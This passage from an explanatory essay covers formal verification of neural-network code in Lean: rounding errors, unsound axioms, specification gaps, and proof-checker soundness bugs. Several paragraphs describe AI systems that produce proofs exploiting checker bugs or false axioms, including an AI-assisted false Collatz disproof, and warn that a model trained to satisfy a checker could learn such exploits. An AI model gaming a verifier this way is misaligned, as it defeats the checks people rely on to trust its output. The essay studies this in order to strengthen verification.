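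Other versions behaved differently depending on the order in which numbers were added. One had an accuracy of 0.11% when PyTorch processed images one at a time on a GPU, and 98.11% when it processed ten at once. Every verifier detected that version, but all ten verifier set-ups that Szász and colleagues tried failed on the precision trick and on the hardest ordering trick. That ordering trick, however, did not activate in any of the eight environments they tested.

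No honest developer would write these sums, but people who use a proof to decide whether to trust someone else's network can't treat rounding as a minor, separate matter.

The best reply is to include rounding in the theorem. Suppose a program adds n numbers in any order. Each addition has a relative error of at most the unit roundoff u, and no number goes through more than n − 1 additions. The total error is therefore at most about:

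$$|\text{computed}-\text{exact}|\;\lesssim\;(n-1)\,u\sum_i |x_i|$$

For the three numbers above, in fp32, this limit is 2 × 2⁻²⁴ × (2²⁵ + 1), or about 4. A verifier that used it would allow for any result between −3 and 5, including 0. The limit is much tighter for ordinary numbers. If a program adds 1,000 numbers of about 0.01 each, the error is at most 0.0006.

However, such limits grow quickly from layer to layer, and Koonce's were already too loose to be useful for a three-layer network. Szász and colleagues point out that a verifier can guarantee its result if it follows the deployed program's exact order of operations, precision and rounding. That should give tighter limits, but the proof then applies only to that set-up.

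Jia and Rinard suggest a way to remove the error completely. If every value entering a layer is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, the exact result of multiplying and adding them is a multiple of s₀s₁. The program can recover it by rounding to the nearest multiple, as long as the largest possible error, E, is less than half the spacing:

$$s_0 s_1 > 2E$$

With s₀ = 1/16 and s₁ = 1/64, exact results are multiples of 1/1024. If the program computes 0.3001 with an error below 1/2048, the exact answer must be 307/1024. However, the network has to work with such coarse numbers, and researchers know less about training robust networks of this kind.

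Proofs about rounding have also become easier to write in Lean. Until August 2026, Lean had no definition of its built-in floating-point numbers that proofs could use, which is why TorchLean has its own model of fp32. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes a new definition that makes it possible to prove in Lean that 0.1 + 0.2 is not equal to 0.3. Lean's developers tested this definition against the computer's own arithmetic but did not prove that the two match.

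The new definition can also mislead people who write specifications. In a Lean theorem, two floating-point numbers are equal only if their bits match, so 0 and −0 are different, although ordinary floating-point comparison treats them as equal. A theorem that two programs always return equal numbers would therefore be false if one returned 0 where the other returned −0.

### A false axiom can prove anything

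A single false axiom can make every proof in a system worthless. Selsam and colleagues give the example of an axiom that x/x = 1 for every x, which leaves out the condition that x is not zero:

$$0 = 0\times 1 = 0\times\frac{0}{0} = \frac{0\times 0}{0} = \frac{0}{0} = 1$$

The derivation uses the false axiom to replace 1 with 0/0 near the start and 0/0 with 1 at the end. Once 0 equals 1, any two numbers a and b are equal, because a − b = (a − b) × 1 = (a − b) × 0 = 0. Lean would then accept a proof that the faulty derivative of softplus is correct.

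Certigrad's first axioms were unsound because they left out conditions on integrals. Selsam and colleagues accepted this in a first draft because a developer who isn't trying to cheat is extremely unlikely to exploit the gap by accident. They were right in this case, since they did not have to change the program when they repaired the axioms.

Their argument is weaker for proofs written by AI. A system that searches for anything the proof checker will accept might find a contradiction in the added axioms that no honest developer would use. The safest remedy is to add no axioms and prove the necessary facts using an established library, as Koonce did.

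Even a consistent library can define an operation differently from the program. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines x/0 as 0. This causes no contradiction because Mathlib proves that x/x = 1 only when x is not zero, but a floating-point program that divides 1 by 0 gets infinity. A theorem about real numbers could therefore hold at x = 0 while the program's result there was useless.

### Libraries, compilers and chips

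Certigrad uses Eigen for matrix arithmetic, so its theorem applies to the running program only if Eigen's operations match the ones in the proof. GPU kernels, compilers and hardware must also behave as a proof assumes. A proof about the source code would have remained valid without ruling out errors from the compiler bug on Anthropic's servers or the faulty machines that Ma and colleagues studied.

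Developers can try to verify these parts too, but that is still very difficult for GPU kernels. For some operations, it is easier to check each result as the program runs. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised such a check for matrix products in the 1970s. Suppose a library returns C as the product of A and B. The program picks a vector r of random zeros and ones and tests whether:

$$A(Br)=Cr$$

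The two sides are always equal if C is correct, and they differ at least half the time if even one entry of C is wrong. This is because the possible vectors form pairs that differ only in the position that multiplies the wrong entry, and the error can cancel out for at most one vector in each pair. Twenty rounds will therefore miss a wrong product less than one time in a million.

Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, while each round of the check takes three million. The check works whether the fault is in the library, the compiler or the chip, as long as the check itself runs correctly. With floating-point numbers, however, the comparison needs a tolerance, and errors smaller than the tolerance will pass.

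### Gaps in the specification

A program can meet its specification and still be useless. Consider the earlier example of a program that draws x from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1 and has a cost of x². Suppose a developer adds 100 to every cost. The true gradient stays the same, because a constant has no slope, but the score-function estimate changes:

$$x^2\,(x-\theta)\quad\longrightarrow\quad (x^2+100)\,(x-\theta)$$

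At θ = 1, this raises the variance from 30 to 10,830, so the program needs 361 times as many draws for the same precision. Both estimates are unbiased, so both satisfy Certigrad's theorem. A stricter specification could limit the variance, but developers would have to decide how much to allow for each model.

The theorem holds even when the loss is wrong, so proving it would not have exposed OpenAI's reversed reward. It also does not cover the accuracy of the labels, the choice of training data, or whether the goal was good.

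Ordinary software has a similar limit. As Metz points out, an application's designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

Developers can test a specification by putting a known bug into the program and checking that the proof fails, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with Signal. If a program that doubles every gradient still passes, the specification is too weak. The test exposes only weaknesses that developers think to test for, and it can't show that they wanted the wrong thing.

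### Points where there is no derivative

A specification for gradients also has to deal with points where the derivative doesn't exist, such as zero for ReLU. Libraries usually return a slope of 0 there. This can give a wrong answer even when the function as a whole has a derivative, as in this example:

$$\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)=x$$

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its correct slope is 1 everywhere. If a library uses the value c for ReLU's slope at zero, backpropagation gives 2c at x = 0, so the usual choice of c = 0 gives a slope of 0. Choosing c = ½ would fix this program but not every program. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, but backpropagation gives c² + c at zero, which equals 1 only if c is about 0.618.

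Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* that, for a broad class of functions including those commonly used in deep learning, backpropagation is correct except on a set of inputs with measure zero. A number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of falling in such a set.

Real data can land there, however. The black background pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are exactly 0, so if a ReLU unit's bias is 0 and its patch of the image is all background, its input is exactly 0. The library's choice of c then determines whether that patch affects the bias. This is usually harmless, but a theorem must either specify what the program returns at such points or, like Certigrad's, exclude them.

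### Errors in the proof checker

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. Confidence in it therefore depends on Lean's proof checker, which had accepted a false proof four months earlier.

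The false proof was a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

A forum post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, includes long extracts from a postmortem published by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, from which any statement follows, and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

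The bug involved data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of trees. To process such a type, the kernel builds a simpler helper type. If the original type had a parameter that none of its fields used, that parameter disappeared from the helper type. The kernel never checked it, so an invalid expression there could lead to a proof of False. The part of Lean that processes ordinary source code would have caught the expression, but a program can bypass that part and send definitions directly to the kernel.

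The disproof also passed Nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust. Nanoda examined the parameter that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. When a proof extracted a field from a record, Nanoda did not verify the name of the record's type, so it wrongly accepted the expression hidden from the official kernel. Nanoda's developers had fixed this a week before the Lean bug was reported, so only an out-of-date version accepted the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of Nanoda's bug.

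The bug was serious because it affected even comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), which announced the fix, advised people who check such proofs to update Nanoda as well. It also promised more testing and more independently written checkers.

A release six days earlier had fixed another bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). That bug did not affect comparator. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reported three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam, Certigrad's lead author and now at OpenAI, had found them with the company's internal models. People have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the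 kernel?* notes.

One of Selsam's bugs was in code outside the kernel. Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean runs, counts the references to each object. A deliberately constructed input could overflow the 32-bit counter, causing the runtime to free memory that the kernel was still using. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove False. The bug shows that a kernel built on a faulty runtime can accept a false proof. This limits a reasonable objection that a commenter on Hacker News (2026) made about an earlier runtime bug, which was that the bug was not in the kernel, where the actual checking is done.

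All three September bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they pose little danger to developers who write and check their own proofs, as Certigrad's developers did. They matter more when a proof comes from a stranger, and may also matter when it comes from an AI system trained to satisfy the checker, because such a system could learn to exploit a bug without anyone intending it to.

### Why several checkers are better than one

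A false proof is less likely to pass several checkers, because it has to exploit a bug in each. The Collatz disproof needed two unrelated bugs, including one in Nanoda that the up-to-date version did not have. Nanoda also rejected the exploits that an OpenAI agent built from another of Selsam's bugs. Because of that bug, the kernel's result when checking whether two expressions were equal could depend on which checks it had already run.

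Separately written checkers can still share a mistake. Nanoda accepted the false proof from Selsam's remaining bug, in which the kernel failed to recognise that an expression might be a proposition. The checker lean4lean was vulnerable to the Collatz bug because its developers had adapted the relevant code from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". Yet Lean's developers believe lean4lean did not have Nanoda's bug, so even a closely related checker can add some protection.

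Running another checker takes little computing time. Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares checkers, lists one that checks Mathlib in 63 seconds of processor time, while the official kernel takes about 34 minutes. In late November 2026 the site had 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, and tested them on 97 invalid proofs. Fifteen, including the official kernel and Nanoda, rejected all 97, and nine accepted at least one. Because the tests are public, developers can fix their checkers to pass them, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that a checker has no undiscovered bugs.
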